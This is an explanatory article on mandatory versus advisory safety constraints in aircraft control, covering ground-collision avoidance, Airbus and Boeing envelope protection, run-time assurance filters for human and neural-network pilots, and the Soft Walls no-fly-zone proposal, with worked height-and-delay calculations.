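# Mandatory versus advisory safety constraints in autonomous aircraft control

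## What it means to enforce a safety limit or to advise on it

In aircraft control, a safety constraint is a limit on the aircraft's state or position meant to keep it out of danger, such as a minimum height above the ground, a no-fly zone, or a maximum angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which causes a stall if it gets too large). Under an advisory constraint, the system warns of the limit and a human decides whether to respect it. Under a mandatory constraint, the system enforces the limit through the controls without needing human approval. Airliners and fighter jets have used both kinds for decades. Designers now face the same choice for drones, air taxis and aircraft flown by software, but most of the experience still comes from aircraft with a pilot on board, and some of it does not apply without one.

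### One limit, four arrangements

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies a safety limit now, from the safe set, which is smaller and contains only the states from which the aircraft can go on satisfying it. Suppose the limit is a floor of 150 metres above the terrain, and an aircraft is sinking towards it at 50 metres a second (about 10,000 feet a minute). The aircraft can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly what a 2g pull gives. Stopping a descent at speed v with acceleration a takes v²/2a of height, here 125 metres, so the pull-up has to begin no lower than 275 metres. If the aircraft is still sinking at that speed at 200 metres, it is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because no control input can keep it above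 the floor.

A human needs time on top of that. If the designer allows five seconds for the pilot to hear a warning, understand it and pull, the warning has to sound at 525 metres, and every further second of delay costs 50 metres. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the time a pull takes to build up. Five seconds is a real design value, though: in the 1998 flight tests that *Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes, symbols typically appeared on an F-16 pilot's display five seconds before the aircraft took over.)

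An advisory constraint only warns the pilot. An alert sounds at 525 metres, but the system does not move the controls. A pilot who pulls up within five seconds does not drop below the floor, but one who takes eight seconds or has fainted hits the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that, as of 2011, most collision avoidance systems on fighters depended on the pilot to respond.

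The aircraft can also apply a soft limit, which warns the pilot and resists the input but can be overridden. For example, the stick grows heavier as the pilot holds the nose down, and a pilot who wants to go lower can push harder. The best-known soft limits concern the flight envelope rather than the ground. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) defines the envelope as the set of operational limits on speed, angle of attack, attitude and so on, beyond which the aircraft's controllability or structure may be at risk. Flight envelope protection is the control software that keeps the aircraft inside those limits. Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws* reports that on Boeing's newer airliners, this software gives the crew tactile "soft stops" along with visual and aural alerts, and that a pilot can go past the stops in an emergency.

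Alternatively, the aircraft recovers by itself but can be overridden. At 275 metres it levels its wings and pulls up, and the pilot needs to act only to stop the recovery. An override is any human action that cancels or overpowers what the system is doing, such as pressing a switch or shoving the stick. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a recovery that needs no action from the pilot but has an override function.

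Finally, the aircraft can recover and accept no override, which makes the floor a hard limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Conditions* (2014) for an Embraer jet concern a control system that prevents the pilot from "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding the limit load factor, the greatest load, in multiples of its own weight, that the airplane should meet in service. This limit is hard because it also prevents the pilot from exceeding it intentionally, whereas a soft limit guards only against doing so inadvertently. Even so, it holds only while the normal control mode is active. AOPA's *A Fly by Wire Future* mentions a guarded switch on Embraer's Legacy and Praetor jets that lets the crew leave the normal mode in an electrical emergency.

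Two very different pilots, one unconscious and one determined to descend, show how far the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | The pilot does nothing | The pilot deliberately pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | The aircraft hits the ground | The aircraft hits the ground |
| Soft limit | The aircraft probably hits the ground, since there is no push to resist | The aircraft goes below the floor if the pilot pushes hard enough |
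| Recovery with override | The aircraft stays above the floor | The aircraft stays above the floor unless the pilot cancels the recovery |
| Hard limit | The aircraft stays above the floor | The aircraft stays above the floor |

People tend to describe both soft limits and overridable recoveries as limits that the pilot can overrule. The two have much the same effect for a conscious pilot with a reason to fly lower. But only a recovery can help an unconscious pilot, because it acts without pilot input, while a soft limit only resists the control inputs a pilot makes.

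None of the four limits can apply everywhere, because the aircraft has to be able to land. Designers therefore write exceptions, which are part of the limit. The F-16 system in the 1998 tests went to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear. This gives the pilot another way to remove the floor, even though the gear handle isn't normally considered an override.

### Who detects, who acts, who can cancel

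The terms "mandatory" and "advisory" each cover who detects the danger, who moves the controls, and who can cancel the movement. These can vary independently. With a ground warning, the machine detects the danger and the pilot acts. The reverse was also possible in the 1998 F-16 tests, where a pilot who judged the aircraft to be in danger could squeeze the gun trigger at any point and the autopilot would fly the recovery.

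*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA on flying with fewer pilots, proposes an independent monitor for both the human pilot and the automation. The monitor would compare their behaviour with a model of "safe flight" that is simple enough to check thoroughly. When it raises an alarm, either the pilot or the automation has to correct the situation. Only the human may override the alarm, so neither "mandatory" nor "advisory" fully describes the design.

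Pilots can also cancel in more than one way, and the ways differ mainly in timing. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements for Auto GCAS that include letting the pilot interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection, and turn the system off. A pilot who interrupts a recovery at 275 metres can see the ground but has only a second or two to think, while one who switched the system off before the dive had plenty of time but did not yet know about the dive. A designer who promises that "the pilot can always override" could mean that the pilot can interrupt a recovery or that the pilot can switch the system off beforehand.

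Who answers for the result is a separate question. Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, define authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action. Software can have authority, which the pilot can often take back in flight, as with the autopilot. They think only a person or an organisation can be accountable. Amy Pritchett similarly says in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that under FAA rules the pilot in command is legally responsible for the outcome however much automation is in use, and cannot delegate that responsibility. This is difficult to reconcile with a hard limit, which leaves the pilot answerable for a manoeuvre that the pilot had no power to stop.

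### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system waits for a human decision before acting, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the human watches and can intervene. Blanks and colleagues call much the same position "over-the-loop". "Out of the loop" can mean either that the design lets no human intervene or that a human supervisor has lost track of what the aircraft is doing. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* complains about the second problem, describing the trouble pilots have "when trying to jump back into the loop". It proposes swapping the roles, so that the pilot flies while the automation monitors the pilot and steps in when necessary.

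These labels fit a particular function better than a whole aircraft. A pilot flying by hand towards the 150-metre floor is in the loop for steering. For the pull-up, the same pilot is in the loop if the aircraft only warns, on the loop if it recovers and accepts an override, and out of the loop if the limit is hard. A pilot on the loop also has limited time to override. In the example, the aircraft reaches its lowest point five seconds after the pull-up begins, so an override after that cannot affect the descent.

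How well each of these positions works depends on where the human is. A pilot on board can see the ground and feel the aircraft's motion. A remote pilot relies on sensor data that arrives slightly late over a radio link, and if the link drops, an advisory constraint can't reach the pilot at all. The legal position is the same, since Pritchett's point about the pilot in command also covers remote pilots. A person supervising several aircraft is even less involved in each flight. Blanks and colleagues expect automation to let one person oversee many flights at once and deal only with what the automation cannot handle. Such a supervisor usually has no stick through which to feel the resistance of a soft limit in the Boeing sense, so the nearest equivalent would be a prompt asking for confirmation. Blanks and colleagues also ask whether a pilot in command has to exercise authority in real time,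 or whether setting the aircraft's behaviour before the flight could count. If it could, the supervisor's override might be a choice made hours earlier.

### Where a limit enters the controls, and whose commands it binds

All of this depends on a computer between the command and the control surfaces. In older aircraft, cables, rods or hydraulic lines connect the stick to the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Fly-by-wire removed that physical connection (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021, *Flying by Feeling*). Sensors measure how the pilot moves the stick, and the computer treats the movement as a request, such as for a particular roll rate or number of g. Software rules called control laws calculate the surface deflections that would meet the request, and actuators move the surfaces. Designers therefore have to add any heaviness the pilot feels in a fly-by-wire stick artificially.

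A flight control system can enforce a limit by changing a request before it reaches the control surfaces. In an earlier document on the Embraer jet with the hard load-factor limit, the FAA (2013) describes control laws that change significantly as the aircraft approaches or exceeds a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail from September 2024 flights of the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test autonomy software. The software on those flights received the pilot's pitch request as a load factor and adjusted it, and other modules converted the result into a pitch rate and then into surface movements. To enforce the g-limit, the software capped the request at 4g, however hard the pilot pulled. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators did not behave exactly as modeled.

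For an altitude floor they blended two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's request + λ × backup manoeuvre, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the margin the aircraft would keep if it flew the backup manoeuvre from its current position, and β sets how sharply the software intervenes. Far from the floor, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. With no margin left, λ is one and the backup manoeuvre has full control. In the test, the pilot tried to fly down through a floor at 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed above it without λ ever reaching one. The aircraft bobbed mildly near the limit as control shifted back and forth. The team could have damped this by cutting the pilot's share of control further, but chose not to. The pilot therefore kept some influence throughout but could not fly through the floor without first disengaging the software. Because the pilot could disengage it, the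 software belongs with the overridable recoveries, though a pilot pushing on the stick might well have called it a hard limit.

The request in the formula need not come from a person. In this arrangement, which engineers call run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches a controller that nobody has fully verified and replaces or modifies its commands when a limit is near. Hobbs and colleagues write that the unverified controller may be a human operator or software. The FAA (2018) similarly describes envelope protection on the Bell 525 helicopter that restrains "the pilot or an autopilot".

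However, a limit need not bind both the human and the machine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines an aircraft controlled by a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules. Three monitors, one of them human, serve as safeguards on the network. The first handles collision avoidance and the geofence (the boundary of the area where the aircraft may fly), the second tracks variables such as angle of attack and speed, and the third is a safety pilot who backs up the collision and geofence protection.

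The difference between enforcing a limit and advising on it matters a good deal when software flies the aircraft. A warning is advice only if someone is there to weigh it. A neural network receives it as one more input, and nobody has verified whether the network will respond. The designer can connect the warning to the controls, which makes it enforcement, or send it to a human elsewhere, which adds delay. The usual argument for allowing an override is that the human pilot may have information the system lacks, and this does not automatically apply to a software pilot. It is therefore consistent to want hard limits on a software pilot's commands and soft limits on a human's. There is less flight evidence for limits on software pilots than the descriptions suggest. Singletary and colleagues designed their system for commands from a human or an AI, and an AI can fly the X-62A, but in these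 tests a human pilot pushed the aircraft toward its limits.

Those who favour enforcement, those who favour advice and those who want an enforced limit with an override disagree mainly about four questions. The first is whether pilots on board act on advice before the five seconds run out. The second is whether remote operators use the final say well or cancel recoveries they should have left alone. The third is how often an enforced limit is itself wrong because of a bad sensor, an old terrain map or a missing exception. The fourth is whether a rule that requires a human in the loop means a person at the controls, a person with a veto, or only a person who is accountable for the flight afterwards.

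## The case for limits the aircraft enforces by itself

Supporters of enforcement argue that pilots in danger often react late or make the wrong input, and that some dangers develop too fast for the aircraft to wait for the pilot to respond. A few go further, such as Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, who wrote that the biggest safety gains would often require "cutting humans out of the decisional loop all together" (quoted in Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism*, 2001). Most supporters want the pilot to keep flying and the aircraft to block only a few inputs that a pilot would almost never have a good reason to make.

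There is some evidence for both claims. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016 and did not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls before Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The evidence on wrong inputs comes from a 2010 study by DLR, the German aerospace centre, which Niedermeier and Lambregts describe in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*. Pilots flew an approach by hand in an A330 simulator while the aircraft was disturbed by a simulated wake vortex, the rotating air that another aircraft leaves behind. Many pilots made the disturbance worse by moving the stick too hard and too abruptly, although they knew one might come. Pilots with little fly-by-wire experience did this most, so some of the problem was probably training rather than stress.

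### Airbus normal law

The best-known enforced limits in airline service are Airbus's, which came into wide use with the A320 in 1988. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners use a control mode called normal law when their systems are working normally. In this mode, the pilot's sidestick mostly commands a load factor, and the aircraft roughly holds its flight path when the pilot lets go. The computers also keep five quantities within hard limits, and the A320's values for these limits are typical.

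| Quantity | Limit in normal law on the A320 |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum a little below the angle that gives the most lift; it varies with the flap setting |
| Load factor | −1g to +2.5g with flaps and slats retracted, 0g to +2g with them extended |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (less at low speed) and 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° |
| Speed | Beyond about 350 knots or Mach 0.82, the computers raise the nose and override a nose-down stick |

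Some of these limits follow from one another. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is about 2.5 at 67°, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

Suppose a ground warning sounds and the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the aircraft is fast, the load factor limit acts first and holds the pull at 2.5g. The aircraft then slows as it climbs, and its angle of attack rises. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that past a certain threshold, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. A centred stick then gives the threshold angle, and a stick held fully back gives the maximum the system permits. If the angle keeps rising, a function called alpha floor automatically adds engine thrust. The pilot can therefore hold the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without stalling it.

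Airbus presents hard limits as giving the pilot more freedom. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reports Airbus's argument that they let pilots get maximum performance from the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling. Very few airline pilots have flown at 2.5g. Without the limit, a pilot trying to clear a hill would have to feel for the stall and would probably use much less than the wing's full capability. Airbus compares the protections to anti-lock brakes, which let a driver press the pedal as hard as possible without judging when the wheels will lock.

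Apart from limiting stress, Airbus's limits partly make up for the speed stability that its control law removes. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed for which the pilot has trimmed it. Niedermeier and Lambregts point out that Airbus's control law removes this tendency because it holds the flight path and lets the speed drift. The aircraft then doesn't meet the usual certification rule on speed stability, so Airbus used the limits to restore an equivalent level of safety at the edges of the envelope. Boeing built artificial speed stability into its control law and chose softer limits. A designer with a different control law from Airbus's might therefore need such limits less.

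Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Other changes may account for some of the drop. Newer airliners also have better displays, engines and ground warnings, crew training has improved over the same decades, and airlines that can afford new aircraft may be better run. Airbus also names Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as aircraft with envelope protection. If the 89% includes them, it supports envelope protection in general but can't show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

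Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people and none of which involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Older aircraft did much of the flying in those years, so without the number of flights in each group it is hard to know how many fly-by-wire accidents to expect. The count also leaves out two fly-by-wire airliners that stalled and crashed in 2008 and 2009, both after sensor faults had disabled their stall protection. In one, the copilot kept commanding nose-up while the stall warning sounded, which supporters of enforcement can fairly cite as an example of how a crew behaved with a warning and no limit. It would be more useful to compare Airbus's and Boeing's fly-by-wire fleets, matched for age and training, but neither Airbus nor Niedermeier and Lambregts do so.

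The limits also depend on the aircraft's systems working. According to Airbus, normal law stays active after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. The aircraft then switches to "alternate law", and the pilot has to remember the limits. Airbus has been retrofitting its older fly-by-wire types since 2020 so that more of the protections and alerts remain in alternate law.

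### What five seconds cost

Normal law can limit load factor without prediction, because the computer can cap the request. Avoiding the ground is harder, because the aircraft has to start its recovery well before it gets there. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 200 feet per second (about 61 metres per second) and can recover with a net upward acceleration of 64 feet per second squared, or roughly 2g. Stopping the descent takes v²/2a, which is 200²/(2 × 64) = 312.5 feet, and each second of delay before the recovery adds 200 feet. An automatic system that needs half a second to react must therefore start at about 413 feet, while a warning that allows the pilot five seconds must sound at about 1,313 feet.

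| Sink rate | Height used by the pull-up | Start height, 0.5 s automatic delay | Start height, 5 s human delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ft/s | 20 ft | 45 ft | 270 ft |
| 200 ft/s | 313 ft | 413 ft | 1,313 ft |
| 400 ft/s | 1,250 ft | 1,450 ft | 3,250 ft |

The height lost to delay grows in proportion to speed, while the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. Waiting for a human therefore multiplies the required height by six in the gentlest of these descents but only by a little over two in the steepest.

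The extra height matters because pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. A military pilot diving at 200 feet per second might plan to begin the pull-up at 800 feet and level off safely at about 490 feet. The warning would sound at 1,313 feet, more than two and a half seconds before the pilot meant to act, while an automatic system set for 413 feet would not activate at all. The warning system can't distinguish this pilot from one who hasn't seen the ground, because at 1,313 feet both are flying the same path.

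Predictions also become less accurate further into the future. If a pilot might change the vertical acceleration by half a g (16 feet per second squared) in either direction, the aircraft's height is uncertain by 2 feet each way after half a second and by 200 feet after five seconds, because the error grows with the square of the time. A designer must either warn early enough for a human to react and accept more false alarms, or warn later and leave some slower pilots too little time. Supporters of enforcement add that false alarms teach pilots to check before they act, which uses up the extra time the early warning was meant to give them.

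This argument does not cover every danger. Airbus itself uses a warning on its H160 helicopter for the vortex ring state, in which a main rotor loses lift. The alert comes five to seven seconds ahead, which Airbus considers long enough for the pilot to react. The case for overriding the pilot is much weaker when there is that much time. The argument also assumes that the aircraft measures its height above the ground correctly and that pulling up is the right response. A system that does not act until 413 feet leaves about two seconds before impact, so the pilot has almost no time to correct it if either assumption is wrong.

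### From a switch to a filter

In its simplest form, run-time assurance adds a monitor, a switch and a backup controller to the primary controller, which is the pilot or software whose commands it checks. The monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second and calculates whether the backup manoeuvre, started now, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As long as it would, with some margin, the primary controller's commands pass through unchanged. When that margin is gone, the switch passes control to the backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and pulling up. Some designs return control as soon as the danger is past, while latched designs keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets set criteria, such as a steady climb.

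A switch is fairly easy to check, but it is crude, because it discards the whole of the pilot's command even when a small change would be enough. A filter changes the command as little as it can. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* gives the standard form, which for a height floor comes to:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u_requested − u‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

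Here h is the height above the floor, dh/dt is its rate of change (negative in a descent), and α is a number the designer picks. The condition limits the sink rate to α times the remaining height. With α = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may sink at up to 100 feet per second when 1,000 feet above the floor, and at up to 20 feet per second at 200 feet. If the pilot asks for 60 feet per second at 1,000 feet, the filter changes nothing. If the pilot asks for 150, the filter gives 100, the closest value it can allow. If the pilot keeps pushing down, the height shrinks by the same fraction every second, so the aircraft keeps getting closer to the floor but never goes through it.

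The choice of α determines how much the filter restricts the pilot. With a pull-up of 64 feet per second squared, the aircraft could recover from a sink rate of about 358 feet per second at 1,000 feet, or 160 at 200 feet. The filter with α = 0.1 forbids most of that range. It would start to slow a 200-foot-per-second descent at 2,000 feet, which is higher than the point where a warning would sound for a pilot who takes five seconds to react. Raising α loosens the limit, but too high a value allows descents that the aircraft cannot stop in time. At α = 0.5, the filter would allow a descent of 500 feet per second at 1,000 feet, which the aircraft would need almost 2,000 feet to stop. For the 200-foot-per-second descent, the largest α that the aircraft could follow is 0.32. The filter would then begin to act at 625 feet, twice the height that a full pull-up needs.

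A filter of this kind therefore gives back some of the height that automation saved, in exchange for a gentler intervention. (The example also treats sink rate as something the controller can command directly. Real aircraft take time to respond, so designers have to build the margin h from the smaller safe set rather than from height alone.)

The X-62A flights of September 2024 tested a method related to this filter, the blend of pilot and backup commands. Singletary and colleagues avoided solving an optimisation problem in flight, which is hard to do quickly for a full aircraft model. They report success on all 14 test points, over five flights in which the pilot was told to break the limits. For the geofence, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In one test the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, and the software held the aircraft parallel to it. The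 backup had nearly all the control throughout, so the pilot had much less influence than in the altitude test.

Limits are harder to enforce when several apply at once. In a combined test, the software had to keep the aircraft out of the forbidden area and above an altitude floor without exceeding 4g. It banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the area, and holding height at that bank takes about 3.9g, which left almost no margin. Enforcing a limit can also push an aircraft towards a danger that no limit covers. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. They also found that the software stepped in relatively far from the altitude floor. The pilot in these tests was as uncooperative as possible, which is a good test of the software's authority, but the guarantee still depends on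 a simplified model of the aircraft that leaves out wind.

### Why a learned controller strengthens the case

The case for enforcing limits on a human pilot has to outweigh decades of training, licensing and trust. A neural network has none of these, and testing alone is not a practical way to establish that trust. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation very strictly limits any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. To show a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, a network would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure, and the count would restart after each retraining. With a run-time monitor, engineers can verify the monitor and the backup instead of the network. The work does not increase with the size of the network or have to be repeated when the network changes.

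Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves too differently from the model the monitor relies on. A network that keeps hitting its limits may be safe but useless, since the backup would be doing most of the flying.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a neural network controller and set out what an aircraft that enforces its own limits would need in practice. They based the analysis on a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", on either the X-62A VISTA or a Learjet. In the test, a network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a filter keeps the wingman clear of the lead and inside a geofence. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control.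 For each signal in the system, the analysts ask what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, did not come at all, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or ended too soon. They then write a requirement to prevent each harmful case.

They began with five kinds of loss, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. One hazard was an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, because a filter that avoids a collision by injuring the safety pilot or overstressing the wing has not made the flight safe. Another was an aircraft leaving its permitted airspace. The resulting requirements show how much an enforced limit needs around it:

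- The filter must correct any command that would break separation or the geofence, and must activate only when necessary. The designers still have to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and for false alarms.
- If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that automatically passes control to the safety pilot.
- The interface must check any geofence that the crew enters in flight, since the aircraft may already be too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it.
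- The filter must act before the separate envelope monitor does. Otherwise that monitor will keep ending the test by handing the aircraft to the pilot. The analysis leaves the size of the buffer open.

The designers did not want to enforce every constraint. Their "soft safety constraints" include keeping out of the lead aircraft's jet wash and staying at least 50 feet behind its tail when the aircraft are close. A brief violation may do no harm, but a long one raises the risk, so they use these rules to shape the network's training and leave any intervention to the safety pilot. These constraints differ from Boeing's soft limits because nothing resists the network when it breaks one. The designers also plan to compare a network trained with the filter to one trained without it, which could show whether a network comes to rely on being corrected.

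The analysis makes a good case for enforcing limits on the network, but the case is weaker for an aircraft with nobody on board, because the final backup is a human safety pilot. The pilot watches the lead aircraft, can take control at any time and has final authority. The flights would take place by day, in clear weather, within set altitudes and with no other traffic close by. In a 2015 VISTA test that the analysis describes, the automatic air collision system only recorded when it would have acted, and avoiding collisions was left to the safety pilot. Have Leash gives software more of that job, but a routine uncrewed flight would still need something to replace the safety pilot. The analysis is also a list of requirements for a flight test, so it cannot show that a system built to them would work.

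### Soft Walls

Normal law keeps an airliner within its flight envelope but does not restrict where the pilot flies it. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320, Andreas Lubitz, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The descent stayed within the envelope, so the protections did not intervene. GantNews reports that the crash led to new calls for software that could take control from a pilot and fly the aircraft to a safe altitude. Airbus and Honeywell had worked on the idea more than ten years earlier, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

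Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more radical version after the same attacks. His "Soft Walls" would make it impossible to fly an airliner into certain areas, such as the centre of a city. FlightGlobal reported that the university worked on it with Boeing's Phantom Works, and that the aircraft would carry a database of the zones' satellite-navigation coordinates. Near a zone, the flight computers would gradually steer the aircraft away and oppose any input towards the boundary. Lee told Salon that the pilot would feel as if something were pushing the nose over. Despite the name, the wall is a hard limit, because the aircraft would eventually stop going that way even if the pilot kept fighting.

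The wall also needs a buffer around the zone it protects. An airliner flying at 150 metres per second in a 30-degree bank turns with a radius of about four kilometres, so one heading straight for the boundary has to start turning at least that far away. Over a city with a busy airport, that buffer includes a lot of ordinary traffic.

Lee argued in his white paper that the surest way to make the system work is to "prohibit override in any form". A hijacker could use an override in the cockpit, and one on the ground would need a secure radio link and an operator, whom an attacker could deceive or threaten. The same reasoning counted against the main rival proposals, which would have let someone on the ground land the aircraft. Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) mentions one from Northrop Grumman, which wanted to fit airliners with electronics from its Global Hawk drone. Lee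 considered his own scheme more moderate because it ran entirely on board and left the pilot as much control as possible while keeping the aircraft out of the zone.

Pilots did not see enforced no-fly zones as a moderate measure. One airline pilot, whom Salon calls P. Smith, said he could accept an aircraft that prevented a stall but not one that "takes navigation into its own hands". The distinction is reasonable. Physics determines the angle at which a wing stalls, and a pilot has very little to gain by exceeding it. People decide in advance where to put a no-fly zone, and their decision may be wrong on a particular day, for example when an aircraft has lost its engines and might have nowhere else to land.

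Lee answered that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. That works for Manhattan, but Salon asks about a quieter road, where a crew might reasonably try to land and nearby residents might lobby for a zone of their own. Software can enforce the zones, but people still have to decide where to put them, which Lee accepted was partly a political, military and ethical question.

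Lee also acknowledged that a passenger with the right radio could jam the satellite navigation. He proposed the aircraft's gyroscopes as a backup, and said the challenge was to have enough layers of backup that jamming would not disable the aircraft. If the backups also fail, the software must either drop the wall or keep it. Dropping it would let anyone with a jammer disable the wall, which Lee wanted to rule out, but keeping it could steer the aircraft away from a zone it isn't near. Lee also gave the example of an engine that catches fire near a zone. The software feeds the engine more fuel to turn the aircraft away, when any pilot would cut the fuel off.

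Ed Badolato, a security consultant, thought the scheme impractical for the 35,000 flights that the United States then had each day. At almost 13 million flights a year, a wall that wrongly turned away one flight in a million would do so about 13 times a year, while the attacks it was meant to stop are extremely rare. Many of those 13 crews would notice only a strange resistance in the controls, but one of them might be short of fuel or trying to reach the nearest runway. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) describes a version that ran with a flight simulator. A simulator can show how the resistance feels to a pilot, but finding out whether the error rate is one in a million or one in a thousand takes years of airline flying.

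## The case for advice that a human may overrule

People who want the pilot to have final authority argue that designers cannot foresee every situation, so a limit that is right on almost every flight will be wrong on some. They add that whoever is responsible for the flight must be able to act when that happens. *Design Principles Commercial Transport Aircraft*, a paper written from the pilot's perspective, describes the pilot's role as using any or all of the available resources to complete the flight safely, and a hard limit takes one of those resources away.

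Ron Rogers pressed this point against Airbus in a column in Aviation Today. Rogers flew the A320 and ran aircraft evaluation programmes for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union. He noted that Airbus's own software has a mode for abnormal attitudes, which suggests that Airbus expects its aircraft to leave the normal envelope occasionally. Severe wake turbulence, for example, could cause this. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, conceded that there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen. But he said that most fatal accidents involve either loss of control or flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Airbus had designed its limits to prevent those.

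Both men therefore accept that designers miss things, but an override helps only if the crew understands the situation better than the designers did. In 2005 a 777 climbing through 38,000 feet near Perth, Australia, pitched up to nearly 20 degrees. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that one accelerometer had failed, and a software error then caused the system to resume using another that had failed earlier. They cite the investigators' remark that complex systems may move human error from the pilots to the engineers, which is a good reason to give pilots an override. But the investigators also thought it nearly impossible for pilots to understand the source of such a problem as it happened, and a crew that cannot tell what has failed may misjudge when to overrule the computer.

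Whether an override saves more aircraft than it loses depends on how often crews need it, how often they use it by mistake, and how often each use ends in a crash. Neither Rogers nor Lauber gives these figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in ten million flights one crew can survive only by exceeding a limit, and that half of such crews would manage it. The override then saves half an aircraft on average. If 20 other crews exceed the limit by mistake, and one in 20 of them crashes, the override loses one aircraft. With five mistaken crews, it would lose a quarter of an aircraft on average, which is less than it saves.

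### What a 777 pilot feels

Boeing (2000) told airlines at the Farnborough Air Show that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how the company built this into its first fly-by-wire airliner. He distinguishes envelope protection, which deters the pilot from passing a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it, and says that the 777 only deters. (Airbus uses "protection" for both.)

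A 777 pilot can stall the aircraft by continuing to pull on the control column, but the controls make this harder and warn against it. Pilots normally use trim to relieve a steady force on the column, and on the 777 they do this by setting a reference speed. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that the computer does not accept a reference speed below a minimum manoeuvring speed. To fly slower, the pilot has to keep pulling against a force that trim cannot relieve. Close to the stall, the column gets heavier still, the automatic trim of the tail stops, and a motor called a stick shaker rattles the column as a warning. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft tends to return to its reference speed, which gives the pilot some help.

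The overspeed limit works the same way in the other direction, so the pilot has to keep pushing. Once the bank passes a set angle, a motor turns the control wheel back against the pilot. The pilot can overpower the motor and bank further, but has to keep holding the force. An anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, wiggy (2015), writes that the 777 drops "lots of hints" but does not prevent a gross overbank or a stall. The 787 uses the same type of pitch control, but its roll control is closer to that of an Airbus because its computers hold the bank angle when the pilot lets go.

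Boeing argues that people perform complicated tasks better when they can see and feel what is happening, especially under stress. It links the two pilots' controls so that each can feel what the other is doing, and motors move the controls when the autopilot is flying. Boeing cites no study for its claim about performance, and it had a commercial interest in making it. In the same statement, it promises 18 to 32% cheaper training than for competing aircraft, partly because pilots already know the controls. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* also gives continuity with older Boeing types as a reason for the design choice, so safety was not the only consideration.

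Soft limits also depend on working sensors. Bartley explains that a total loss of air data puts the 777 into a secondary mode without envelope protection, much as failures can remove Airbus's limits. The 777's column then no longer gets heavier as the pilot nears a limit. According to Aviation Today, a 777 pilot can also give up the computers' help by using a guarded switch for direct control, whereas Airbus provides no single switch for this.

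### Breaking the aircraft or hitting the ground

Rogers's best-known argument is that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to risk damaging the wings. Airbus limits the load factor to 2.5g, the design limit, but the structure has a 50% safety margin, which extends to about 3.75g. Rogers accepted that more than 3.8g might damage the structure, but observed that it "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

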